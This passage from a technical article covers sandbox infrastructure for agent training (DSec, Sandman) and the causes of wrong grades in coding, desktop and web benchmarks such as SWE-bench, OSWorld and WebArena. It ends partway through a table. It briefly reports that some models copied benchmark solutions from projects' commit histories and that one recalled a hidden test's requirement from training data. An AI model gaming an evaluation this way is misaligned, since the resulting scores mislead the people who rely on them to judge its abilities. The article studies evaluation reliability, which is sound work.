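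DSec fetches image data only when a program in the sandbox reads it. The images stay on a distributed file system, which is fast for large reads but slow for small ones. DSec therefore copies the file names, sizes and locations to each server in advance, so that searching directories needs no network traffic. When a program reads a file, the system fetches a larger block that includes the neighboring data. Anything the agent writes goes to the server's own disk.

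Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 containers on ten servers, using tasks from a real evaluation. They measured the time until all tasks had finished, not only until the containers had started.

| | Time to finish all tasks | Written to disk per server |
|---|---|---|
| Full download | over 60 minutes | over 1,600 GB |
| Loading on demand | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Images already on the server | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |

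The tasks themselves wrote about 600 GB per server (last row). Loading images on demand added roughly 100 GB, compared with about 1,000 GB for full downloads, so it cut image data by close to 90%. With full downloads, containers were still waiting to start 20 minutes into the test.

Yan and colleagues decided against loading on demand for Sandman because it would have required an extra component on every server. That makes sense for their workload, since a run with at most 88 images can keep most of them in the servers' local storage. In their records, a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to create when the server had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when the image was already there. A job that uses each image only three times would have to fetch images much more often.

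### Sharing processors and memory

Most sandboxes are idle at any given moment, so operators can set limits that add up to more processor cores and memory than a server has. This is called overcommitting, and DeepSeek relies on it heavily. At its peak of 380,000 sandboxes, DeepSeek's DSec has about 13 sandboxes per core and less than 0.7 GB of memory per sandbox, while DeepSeek's example of a sandbox request sets limits of four cores and 4 GB.

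Overcommitting can cause trouble if many sandboxes become busy at once, especially if a task has a time limit or the grader times it. When Huang and colleagues ran a chess program alongside other work that took up half of a server's capacity, the program's time per step rose by 45.2%. Giving the other work a lower priority hardly helped, because modern processor cores run two threads at once and the two compete for the same hardware. When DSec also kept unrelated work off the second thread, the increase fell to 17.3%.

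Memory is harder to share than processor time, since an idle sandbox still holds its data. MicroVMs waste the most because they keep their own copies of file data that the host already holds. DSec lets them read the host's copy directly, which cut peak memory use by 40.2%. It also returns memory to the host if the file data stored there hasn't been used by a microVM for a while. This reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2%, though it barely changed the peak.

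Sandman doesn't overcommit. Each sandbox reserves all the resources it may use, typically two virtual cores and 8 GiB of memory. One of Amazon's server types has enough processors for 46 such sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. The sampled sandboxes used an average of 1.9% of their reserved memory. This wastes memory, but Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same runs. Even if overcommitting halved the cost of the sandboxes, it would save at most 2% of the GPU cost, and the sandboxes would be more likely to slow each other down.

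### Pausing when training is interrupted

DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. The sandboxes run on separate servers and survive, but in earlier versions the harness ran on the GPU machines and was lost. To continue an attempt, the training program had to restart the harness and go through a log of the agent's commands. It took the results of finished commands from the log instead of rerunning them, since running a command twice can do damage. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would add it again.

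Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the harness has also run on DSec. A sandbox contains the harness and its tools, and a second container next to it keeps track of the attempt. When the GPUs become available again, the training program reconnects and carries on from the same point.

Thousands of idle sandboxes would take up memory, so the training program has DSec pause them. For a container, DSec freezes all processes and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves the memory and processor state in a snapshot and ends the virtual machine. The next command sent to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically. Huang and colleagues don't report how much memory this saves or how long resuming takes.

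*NitroBox* can save the running processes partway through an attempt and restore them later, so that an agent can try several continuations from the same point during training.

### Removing sandboxes that nobody is using

If a trainer's request for a sandbox times out after Kubernetes has accepted it, the sandbox starts anyway. The trainer then requests a second one, and the first keeps running because nothing deletes it. In a stress test of Sandman, 5,904 sandboxes were left over in this way until the whole job ended. At the worst point, there were at least 4,181 more sandboxes than agents to use them.

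This happens most when the cluster is slow, and the extra sandboxes slow it further. If a caller leaves before its sandbox is created, Sandman now waits for the sandbox and then either deletes it or, if a warm pool is in use, keeps it there for another caller.

Kubernetes can report an error even after it has stored a new sandbox. Sandman therefore gives each request a random identifier. After an error, it looks for a sandbox with the expected name and deletes it only if the identifier matches. This check is necessary because two requests can end up with the same name. In 40 trials of such a conflict, a simpler version that deleted the sandbox after any error removed the other request's sandbox every time.

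Yan and colleagues ran the final version through 1,000 trials on a simulated Kubernetes interface and 25 on a real cluster, and found no abandoned sandboxes. If the trainer crashes, Sandman loses its record of pending deletions, but Kubernetes has a record of which trainer each sandbox belongs to and removes the sandboxes along with the trainer. Sandman doesn't regularly search for abandoned sandboxes, so any left behind for an unknown reason could stay until the job ends.

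DSec gives every sandbox a time limit and removes it when the limit expires. This clears abandoned sandboxes whatever caused them to be abandoned, but they keep their memory until then. The limit must also be long enough that DSec doesn't delete a sandbox whose agent is waiting for the model. OpenSandbox, another open-source manager, also relies on time limits. Yan and colleagues canceled 215 requests in a test with a four-hour limit, and 191 of the sandboxes kept running. The default limit of ten minutes would have cleared them much sooner.

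Programs inside a sandbox need cleaning up too. If a command times out, Sandman stops it and the other processes in its group, because leftover processes had made some sandboxes unusable. Sandman also limits how much output it stores. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent once ran a command that prints the same text forever, and the log grew to tens of gigabytes.

Sandman can also clean a grading sandbox and reuse it, at most eight times. Yan and colleagues found that this required 29% fewer new sandboxes per grading than a warm pool that used each sandbox once. It saved little else, because the reused sandboxes also had to wait for their next task. In replays of eight recorded workloads, creating a fresh sandbox for every grading took the fewest machine-hours. How often cleaning works depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Sandman had to replace the sandbox after only 8 of 64,199 checks.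 On SWE-Gym, another collection of repository tasks, it had to do so after 23.7% of checks, often because running the tests had rebuilt files.

### Making environments in bulk

Reinforcement learning at this scale needs tens of thousands of different tasks, and each needs an environment where the software installs and the tests run. People set up the dozen repositories in SWE-bench by hand, but they can't do that for thousands.

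SWE-rebench, one of the datasets in Tencent's gVisor test, comes from an automated version of the SWE-bench method. A program collects issues and their fixes from GitHub, a language model works out how to install each repository, and test runs check whether the installation works. SWE-smith starts from the repository instead of the issue. It sets up a working copy once, then automatically introduces bugs and keeps those that make an existing test fail. Many tasks can then share one image, which reduces the storage and startup work they need. However, artificial bugs may differ from those users report.

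DeepSeek has agents build environments for other agents. A building agent works in an ordinary DSec sandbox, where it installs packages, starts services and tries things out. When the environment works, the agent saves the changes on the disk as a snapshot, and DSec can start new sandboxes from it. Nobody has to write separate build instructions, and the environment runs on the same platform where the agent built it. DeepSeek gives the building agents rules to keep the environments from slowing down its servers, and an internal system checks the environments' quality. DeepSeek also removes leftover files before the snapshot is saved, since they could contain the answer.

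Meituan's engineers also generated the software, using a pipeline described in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*. The pipeline takes a short description of a field of work, designs tools for that field and databases for the tools, and writes the code. A debugging agent helps test and repair the code. Over 95% of the tool designs became working tools. The pipeline produced over 60 tools for each of more than 20 fields, along with a map of which tools depend on which others.

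To make a task, the pipeline picks a chain of tools from this map and fills the databases with the entries the chain needs. It then writes an instruction, a description of the user and the grading criteria. The chain is a known way to do the task, like the reference solution in a repository task. The pipeline makes the environment harder by adding tools, but only tools whose dependencies are already in place. If it added tools at random, the databases could contradict each other, and an agent that did everything right might get an error and a failing grade.

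The 95% success rate covers only whether the tools run. Whether a task is fair depends on its instruction and grading criteria, which the pipeline also generates and checks automatically. For repository tasks, Sandman's users can run a test before training that takes little compute and checks that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. Yan and colleagues put the compute required at 0.06 to 0.14 machine-hours per task, so 100,000 tasks would need 6,000 to 14,000 machine-hours.

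## When does correct work get a failing grade?

Correct work can fail because of the machine that runs the tests or because the tests check for something the instruction left out. These false fails lower a benchmark score and, in training, discourage correct work.

### The same patch on different machines

Faults of the machine show up when the code stays the same and only the conditions change. This is how Yan and colleagues found the 15 reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified whose verdicts changed. They varied eight conditions, with two settings each:

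| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Processor time | unlimited, or at most one processor's worth |
| Processor cores | all, or one |
| Memory limit | four times the reserved amount, or exactly that amount |
| Outgoing network | open, or blocked |
| User account | administrator, or ordinary user |
| Shared memory | 64 MiB, or 1 GiB |
| Python's hash seed, which affects the order of some collections | random, or fixed |
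| Time zone | UTC, or one of ten others |

Yan and colleagues tested 16 of the 256 possible configurations, chosen so that they could still distinguish the effect of any one condition from the joint effect of two others. They graded all 500 solutions twice in each configuration and checked every changed verdict against the logs.

The verdict was stable for 481 tasks. It depended on the network for 11 tasks and on the processor limits for 4. Two tasks failed every time because of problems with their images, and two got different verdicts under identical conditions. The other five conditions did not change any verdicts, which is a little surprising, since time zones and ordering are familiar causes of unstable tests.

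SWE-bench Verified may be less affected than most collections because engineers had screened its tasks. In SWE-Gym, the results of 115 of 2,401 tasks (4.8%) depended on the conditions they ran under, compared with 3% in SWE-bench Verified. Twenty-two SWE-Gym tasks built on the data library modin ran out of memory at 8 GiB, the usual allowance at Amazon, but passed at 16 GiB.

Reference solutions can't reveal every problem of this kind, because an agent's correct patch may need something that the developers' patch didn't. For example, some agents at Amazon installed placeholder packages, and whether their patches passed then depended on which user account ran the tests.

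### Grading without a network

Blocking the network causes most of the changed verdicts in SWE-bench Verified, but developers have good reason to block it, since the fix for a public bug is usually online. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training system from Huawei, avoids this problem by putting everything the tests need into the image beforehand. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised release of a benchmark that had 731 public repository tasks, blocks the network only while the agent works and reopens it for grading, because 32 tasks have to download something then.

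If an image is packed in advance with only the libraries that the reference solution uses, an agent that solves the problem with a different library will fail. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examines this risk by rerunning the same tests on patches that had already passed, with different sets of libraries available.

### When the grading software breaks

Dan and colleagues found many faults in the original grading software of SWE-Bench Pro. On Go tasks, it ran the whole repository's tests instead of only those that decided the grade, and sometimes ran out of memory or time. On Python tasks, a tool that runs tests in parallel set the number of worker processes automatically. It started up to 128 of them for small test files, crashed, and reported that no tests had run.

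In 16 tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file, so a correct patch could fail because of one unrelated or unstable test in that file. Another task had a test that needed a missing program. The test framework skipped the test, and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

In one task, every correct patch had to update a file of sample settings, but the hidden tests came with changes to the same file. The old grader could not apply those changes on top of the agent's version, so it gave a failing grade. Conflicts like this caused 44 runs by two models to fail. The new grader restores such files before adding the hidden tests, and no run has failed this way since.

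Yan and colleagues found that clean-container grading can cause a similar conflict. Some task images already contain edits to the repository, and these end up in the agent's patch. The patch may then fail to apply in the fresh sandbox, where the same edits are already present. Sandman now removes the image's own edits and tries again. In a short training run, it had to do this in 165 of 640 gradings, all on six tasks. Those tasks had 168 gradings and 72 passes, so at least 69 passes came from patches that would otherwise have scored zero.

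### Checking the machine before grading

A test run that the machine cut short looks much like one with failing code, so this kind of false fail is hard to notice. At Amazon, some grading requests didn't specify a time limit, so Sandman used its default of 300 seconds instead of the intended 1,800. Some reference solutions failed as a result, but passed when the engineers regraded them with the longer limit.

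Sandman now runs a *probe*, a small program that measures conditions inside the grading sandbox before the tests start. It reads the network access, processor cores and quota, memory limit, user account, time limit, hash seed and time zone, and compares them with the values the training program declared. If any value doesn't match, Sandman doesn't grade in that sandbox. Yan and colleagues tested the probe by declaring wrong time limits and hash seeds for 240 fresh sandboxes, and it detected every mismatch. Among 7,514 stored readings, 116 showed a memory mismatch between 8 GiB and 16 GiB.

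The probe can't check a condition that nobody declared or that it can't read, and it doesn't check whether the tests are fair.

When something still breaks during grading, the trainer should not record a score of zero. Sandman retries when it detects an infrastructure failure, and if there is still no verdict, the trainer replaces the attempt with a new one. Only patches that fail the tests or can't be applied get a zero. Du and colleagues instead keep the broken attempt in the training batch but give it a weight of zero, so it has no effect on the model. Attempts that the agent failed to finish still count in their training.

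Both rules depend on distinguishing the machine's failures from the agent's. If an agent fills the memory with a careless command, the crash may look like an infrastructure failure. Excusing it would keep the model from learning to avoid such commands, but penalizing every crash would punish agents for faults they didn't cause. A probe helps because it at least shows that the machine had the memory it was supposed to have when grading began.

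Time limits can also cause correct work to fail. In the tests of SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit. Dan and colleagues graded whatever patch existed at that moment, and 65 of the 78 passed. If they had counted every timeout as a failure, Gemini would have scored about ten percentage points lower on the 642 tasks.

### How much do memory and processors change a score?

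The best controlled measurement comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed from the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of sandbox errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated this as both the guaranteed amount and a hard limit, and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed containers to exceed it briefly.

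The engineers then ran the benchmark with six allowances, from the exact recommendation to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Allowance | Runs with infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the allowance had no effect. Tripling the allowance prevented more than half of the errors but barely affected the score, because most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. These crashes were therefore seldom false fails in the strict sense.

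As resources increased beyond three times the recommended amount, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain, so the extra resources must have helped agents solve tasks. For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model. Some agents start by installing a large set of data-science libraries, and if there isn't enough memory, the attempt ends before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

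An agent that runs out of memory has failed fairly if the memory limit is a deliberate part of the task. The failing grade may be false if the limit merely comes from how somebody configured a cluster, because the score then partly measures the cluster.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores on 227 tasks, each attempted ten times, rose by 1.54 points with up to five times the baseline memory. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench, though the size of the effect varied. Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously, so nobody can correct leaderboard scores for extra resources by subtracting a fixed number of points.

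Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher hard limit for each task, far enough apart to absorb short spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ measurably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee worked. Sandman sets both to the same value, the arrangement that caused trouble in Anthropic's cluster. This is probably harmless for most tasks because Sandman's sandboxes use so little of their memory, but it isn't harmless for the modin tasks.

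### Tests that check more than the instruction

Even on a perfect machine, correct work can fail when the hidden tests and the instruction disagree. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to extend vuls, a security scanner, so that it lists the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application whose name the scanner can't read, in a folder called "Sample.app". In two of the configurations that Dan and colleagues tried, agents followed the instruction and used the folder name instead, so their programs reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

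The original developers' patch removes the ending from names, but the instruction told agents to preserve names exactly, apart from surrounding spaces. No agent passed the task. When Dan and colleagues added to the instruction that the ending should be removed, all five systems they tested passed.

The instruction can also be plainly wrong. In one task for a collection of web applications, the instruction specified a function that takes one kind of object, but the hidden test called the function with another.

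Such mismatches arise because these benchmarks reuse tests that maintainers wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the person who made it. The maintainers had no reason to consider whether someone who had read only the issue could pass. Of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues classified 141 mainly as having unstated requirements and 15 as having contradictions. Not all of these are proven false fails, since 94 of the 141 came from a final review of the whole set rather than from a confirmed complaint about the task.

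### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove these problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 remained. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults had survived the screening. OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro and advised others to do the same. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the advice.

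| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Selected for close review | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Reviewers | at least six engineers per task; another team rechecked the faults | AI agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Judged faulty | 59.4% of those reviewed, or about 82 | 200 by agents and researcher; 249 by engineers |
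| Share of the whole set | about 16% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI reviewed, not of the whole benchmark. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that a good model kept failing, and unfair tests will be common among those. The other 362 tasks got no such review. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can't reject every correct solution, but those tests might reject some.

In the February audit, 35.5% of the reviewed tasks had tests that required a specific implementation. In one task, for a program that draws diagrams of code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution with any other function name failed immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the issue didn't cover. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in one pull request, and the tests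 covered all three, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and failed because of the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

Unfair tests favor models that saw the original fix in training, because those models can pass by recalling it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software.

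OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. That figure includes tasks with tests so weak that they can pass incomplete work, rather than fail correct work. The agents judged weak tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without these tasks, the two reviews give similar figures, 23.3% and 24.7%. Most of the remaining tasks have overly strict tests, instructions that omit a requirement, or misleading instructions, all of which can cause correct work to fail.

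Models can still pass some of the "broken" tasks, though. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than they could have scored by passing only the sound tasks and the ones with weak tests. Some must have guessed what the tests required, or already had the answer. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

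OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests its models fail. But Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, had good reason to defend its own benchmark, and the engineers working with Dan and colleagues confirmed many faults of the same kinds. The exact percentage is a matter of judgment, as the gap between 200 and 249 shows.

### How large must a gap between models be?

An agent's score can change from run to run, even on the same machine with the same tests. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

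Suppose two agents are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

If the errors follow a normal distribution, one agent or the other will lead by at least 3 points by chance in about 16% of such comparisons. Averaging ten runs per agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points, which makes a 3-point lead by chance very unlikely.

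More runs don't help if one agent had more memory or a longer time limit, because it has that advantage in every run. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known and match. That seems reasonable, and perhaps even lenient for Terminal-Bench, where scores differed by 6 points, or about five of the 89 tasks, between the strictest and the most generous machine.

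Unfair tests that every model fails shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. If 16% of the tasks have such tests, a lead of 5 points on the fair tasks shrinks to 4.2 points overall. The order becomes doubtful among the strongest models, which have solved most of the fair tasks and differ mainly in how often they guess or remember what an unfair test requires.

Repairing the tasks removes that problem but leaves very little difference in scores to compare. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks out of 642. Dan and colleagues don't treat gaps this small as differences in ability.

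## How are desktop and browser tasks reset and graded?

A repository task leaves its result in files, and the grader runs tests on them. In a desktop or browser task, the result may be a paragraph in an open document, a browser setting or an order in a web shop's database. Resetting the task means restoring open windows and accounts as well as files, and the grader has to read each result from wherever the application stores it.

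### A desktop task in OSWorld

Xie and colleagues wrote a configuration file for each OSWorld task that specifies a snapshot (the complete saved state of a virtual machine), the steps that prepare the task, and the functions that grade it. The machine starts from a general snapshot, and a short script then puts it in the state the task requires, because a separate snapshot for each task would have taken up gigabytes.

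In one simple OSWorld task, which Epoch AI quotes in a review of the benchmark, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The host restores the snapshot, and the setup script opens the spreadsheet at 260% zoom. The agent receives a screenshot and replies with a line of Python that moves the mouse, clicks or presses keys. It then gets a new screenshot and chooses its next action. OSWorld can also provide the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's text description of windows and buttons for screen readers.

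Before grading, a post-processing step can save open files or bring a window to the front, since a change that exists only in a program's memory is hard to inspect. A "getter" function then extracts the relevant part of the final state, and an "evaluator" function checks whether it is correct. For the spreadsheet, the evaluator checks whether the zoom level has gone down.

Other applications need other getters. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the grader reads the browser's cookie data from the virtual machine and checks that none from Amazon are left. Some graders had to decrypt account information in the mail program Thunderbird. If the right answer changes over time, like a paper's citation count, the grader looks it up online during grading. Writing and checking a grader took about two hours per task, and the setup took another hour.

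These graders check only the part of the machine that the task concerns. If the agent zoomed out and also deleted a column, the zoom check would still pass. Xie and colleagues found no efficient way to detect such side effects. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in older Windows programs, records the relevant state before and after each run so its graders can compare the two. The system writes all changes to a temporary disk layer and discards that layer after grading.

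### A website task in WebArena

The sites in WebArena run on real open-source software filled with data from real websites. The shop has about 90,000 products and the forum has 127,390 posts. Each site has its own container image, which includes the database. Restarting a site from its image resets it and takes between a few seconds and a minute. A stored cookie logs the agent in as a user with a history, such as a shop customer who has placed over 35 orders in two years.

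The grader's method depends on the request:

| Request | What the grader requires |
|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | exactly "Samantha Jones" |
| Find the name and email address that belong to a phone number | an answer that contains both |
| Compare walking and driving time between two places | a language model agrees that the answer means 2 hours 58 minutes on foot and 21 minutes by car |
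| Show the merge requests assigned to me | the browser is at the right address |
| Ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York City | a new post with the right text in the right place |

To grade the last of these, the program finds the address of the most recent post, opens the page and extracts the text. It then checks that the address contains "/f/nyc", which marks the forum's New York section, and that the text contains "a car in NYC". The steps the agent took don't affect the grade. Other graders query the site's database or its programming interface.

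A version of GPT-4 compares answers, and it agreed with human judgment on 39 of 40 examples. Some requests have no answer, such as one for the shop's telephone number, which isn't on the site. The agent passes these tasks if it reports that they can't be done.

### What a snapshot can't restore

Restoring a virtual machine does not reset servers outside it, so a file that an agent uploads to Google Drive is still there afterward. Eight OSWorld tasks use Google Drive, and Epoch AI notes that most evaluations leave them out because Google accounts are hard to automate. This is why some scores cover 361 tasks and others cover all 369.

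With self-hosted sites, the evaluator controls the server, but agents can still interfere with each other. If two agents used the same copy of the forum at once, the most recent post might come from the other agent, and the grader would judge the wrong work. Agents that change a site therefore need separate copies or must take turns, with a reset in between. Many WebArena tasks only require looking something up, so agents doing them can share a site without resets.

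The grader also has less access on an outside site. In one of the 416 desktop tasks in *OS-MAP* (2025), the agent adds an item to the shopping cart on the website of Decathlon, a sports retailer. The grader can't query Decathlon's database, so the system opens the cart page after the agent has finished and reads the result.

A task can start in the wrong state even when the snapshot is perfect. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from the team that maintains OSWorld, describes a task in which the user asks the agent to paste a screenshot "to where my cursor is located". The setup script opens a document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer and presses the down arrow eight times, which should put the cursor on the ninth line. If Writer is still loading, the key presses are lost, and an agent that does what the user asked puts the picture in the wrong place. The team changed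 the script to wait for the file to open and adjusted the pauses for different types of machine.

Booking tasks depend on dates and expire, so XLANG Lab had to lengthen some booking windows from four months to more than eight. Websites also show agents a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), block certain countries, or change their layout. Speedtest.net removed its option to export results as a file, which changed an OSWorld task that nobody had edited.

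Resets also work differently on each operating system. *OS-Omni* (2026), which covers five, restores a snapshot on Linux and a stored disk on Windows, and clones a clean virtual machine for macOS and a clean simulator for iOS. On Android, it resets the apps and device settings through a command-line tool. This is less thorough than replacing the whole machine because any setting the reset commands don't cover would carry over to the next task.

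### Live sites, copies and generated sites

Benchmark designers can avoid many of these problems by not using live websites, though this makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how web agents handle unreliable sites, used three kinds of benchmarks. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon and Google Maps. WebArena uses self-hosted sites, and REAL uses imitations of well-known sites, such as a copy of Amazon called Omnizon.

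| | Realism | Repeatability | Risk that the agent finds the answer online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live site | complete, including pop-ups and bot checks | poor, since content and access change | high, because the agent needs the open web |
| Self-hosted site with copied data | real software and data, but few sites | good, if each run starts from the same image | low, if the sandbox blocks outside addresses |
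| Imitated or invented site | depends on how much the builder reproduced | good, if the evaluator can reset it | low, if the sandbox blocks outside addresses |

Benchmarks that use live websites become less usable as pages change or disappear. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a text-based way for agents to use the web, includes questions about live pages. Its evaluation had to leave out questions whose pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer, which left 420. *ScaleCUA* (2025) avoids live-site benchmarks, partly because most of the sites are hosted in the United States. Researchers elsewhere, particularly in China, can't always reach them, and different VPN services give different results.

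A live site also limits grading because only its owner can inspect the server, so WebVoyager uses a language model to judge success. A language model can be the better choice even when a fixed check is available. REAL offers both a language model and a fixed check of the data stored in the browser, and *WAREX* used the model because it was more accurate.

Self-hosting keeps the content the same only as long as people can still get the files. *Web$hell* left out 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they need could no longer be downloaded.

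The main drawback of self-hosting is the labor of building the sites. WebArena has only a handful, each built by hand. Several recent projects have coding agents build the sites instead. *WebAnything* (2026) takes the address of a real site, observes its pages and behavior in a browser, and reconstructs it. The agent's own checks can miss places where the copy differs from the original. *WebHarbor* (2026) starts from the tasks and rebuilds only the pages, data and functions they require. People then inspect the result and try the tasks, and coding agents fix what doesn't work.

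*WebHarbor* criticizes earlier generated sites as poor imitations. In its comparison, one project's version of Amazon has a different layout, and another project has no Amazon-like shop. Although this criticism comes from a competitor, the differences matter to anyone who wants to predict how an agent will do on the actual Amazon. They may matter less for training, since an agent could learn to search, compare and fill in forms on a shop that doesn't resemble any particular site.

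### Running many desktops at once

XLANG Lab first distributed OSWorld as a virtual machine that people ran on their own computers, which was slow and used up most of the computer's resources. In 2024, the team put the virtual machines inside containers, so one server could run 8 or 16 desktops. It later moved OSWorld to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 desktops now run at once and a full evaluation takes minutes instead of more than ten hours. Microsoft's Windows Agent Arena had earlier cut its evaluation to 20 minutes by running desktops in parallel in the cloud.

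The cloud machines were slow after their first start because Amazon loads disk images on demand. LibreOffice took a minute to open while the setup script was trying to open a document. XLANG Lab cut the image from 50 to 25 GB and changed the disk settings.

Fifty desktops are enough for an evaluation, but training needs far more. A trainer that works on 64 tasks at a time and makes eight attempts at each needs 512 desktops. Huang and colleagues run some of DeepSeek's computer-use tasks in microVMs, and one server can hold more than 512 of them, so this scale is feasible for Linux desktops that work in a microVM. The full virtual machines that other systems need start from prepared images or snapshots, and make up only a small part of DeepSeek's sandboxes.

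The length of a task matters as much as the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task in XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. If actions take equally long in both, each attempt occupies a desktop about ten times as long. A one-minute reset then hardly matters, but a crash near the end wastes much more work.

### Repairs to OSWorld and WebArena

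In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, after about ten people had spent two months on roughly 300 reported problems. Many came from graders that accepted only one of several correct results. One task is to set double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the repaired grader should accept the result whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them. When a user asks to join two tables but doesn't specify what to do with the second header row, every sensible way of joining them now earns full marks. XLANG Lab also made the graders tolerate small differences in color, image rendering and cell format.

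Tasks that are meant to be impossible have a similar problem. OSWorld marked one task as impossible because the code editor VS Code has no built-in setting for a background picture, but an agent found an extension that adds one. As agents improve, they will find such solutions more often, and a grader that passes only agents that give up will fail them.

Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after these repairs and still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. In one, the user wants to see rental cars for the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader also requires pickup and return at noon. In another, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but Epoch AI got 25.27. Other errors favor the agent. The grader for the oversized spreadsheet cells accepts any reduction in zoom, even to an impractical 10%.

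One reviewer examined every task and a second checked a sample, so the 10% depends partly on their judgment. The two disagreed about a request to align a text box on a slide, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. In one task, a hotel search on TripAdvisor, the grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

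Repairs make scores from different dates hard to compare, because a change to the instructions or the grader can raise a score even if the model stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 release changed most of the task instructions, and about 10% have changed since then. XLANG Lab describes its approach as more cautious, and says it mainly changed graders and rewrote instructions only when necessary.

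Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists the best agent at 90.2%, well above the 72% that people reached in the original study. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, the benchmark can measure little further improvement. The highest achievable score could be above 90%, though, because agents can pass faulty tasks that have lax graders, and some of the faults may have been fixed.

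The score also doesn't show how well an agent uses a mouse. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in Yutori's table without a separate channel for running code, but it may not have done everything by clicking. Epoch AI saw an earlier Claude model, also without such a channel, install a Python package to work on a spreadsheet.

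WebArena Verified, by El hattami and colleagues, made similar repairs to WebArena in 2025. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the new version's revised instructions, corrected answers and two new kinds of grader. One checks the agent's reply, and the other searches the browser's network traffic for the request that a correct action would send. Both follow fixed rules, so the same run always gets the same grade.

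The network check works for agents that click through a site, but it can fail other agents that complete the task correctly. An agent called Baya, for example, uses the sites' APIs. It can create the requested forum post without sending the browser request the grader checks for, so it fails even though the post exists. To test Baya, its developers returned to WebArena's original graders for such tasks but kept the revised instructions.

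### How many failing grades are wrong?

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 failing grades from five benchmarks. Two language models independently judged each run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failing grades reviewed | Correct work | Broken task |
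|---|---|---|---|---|
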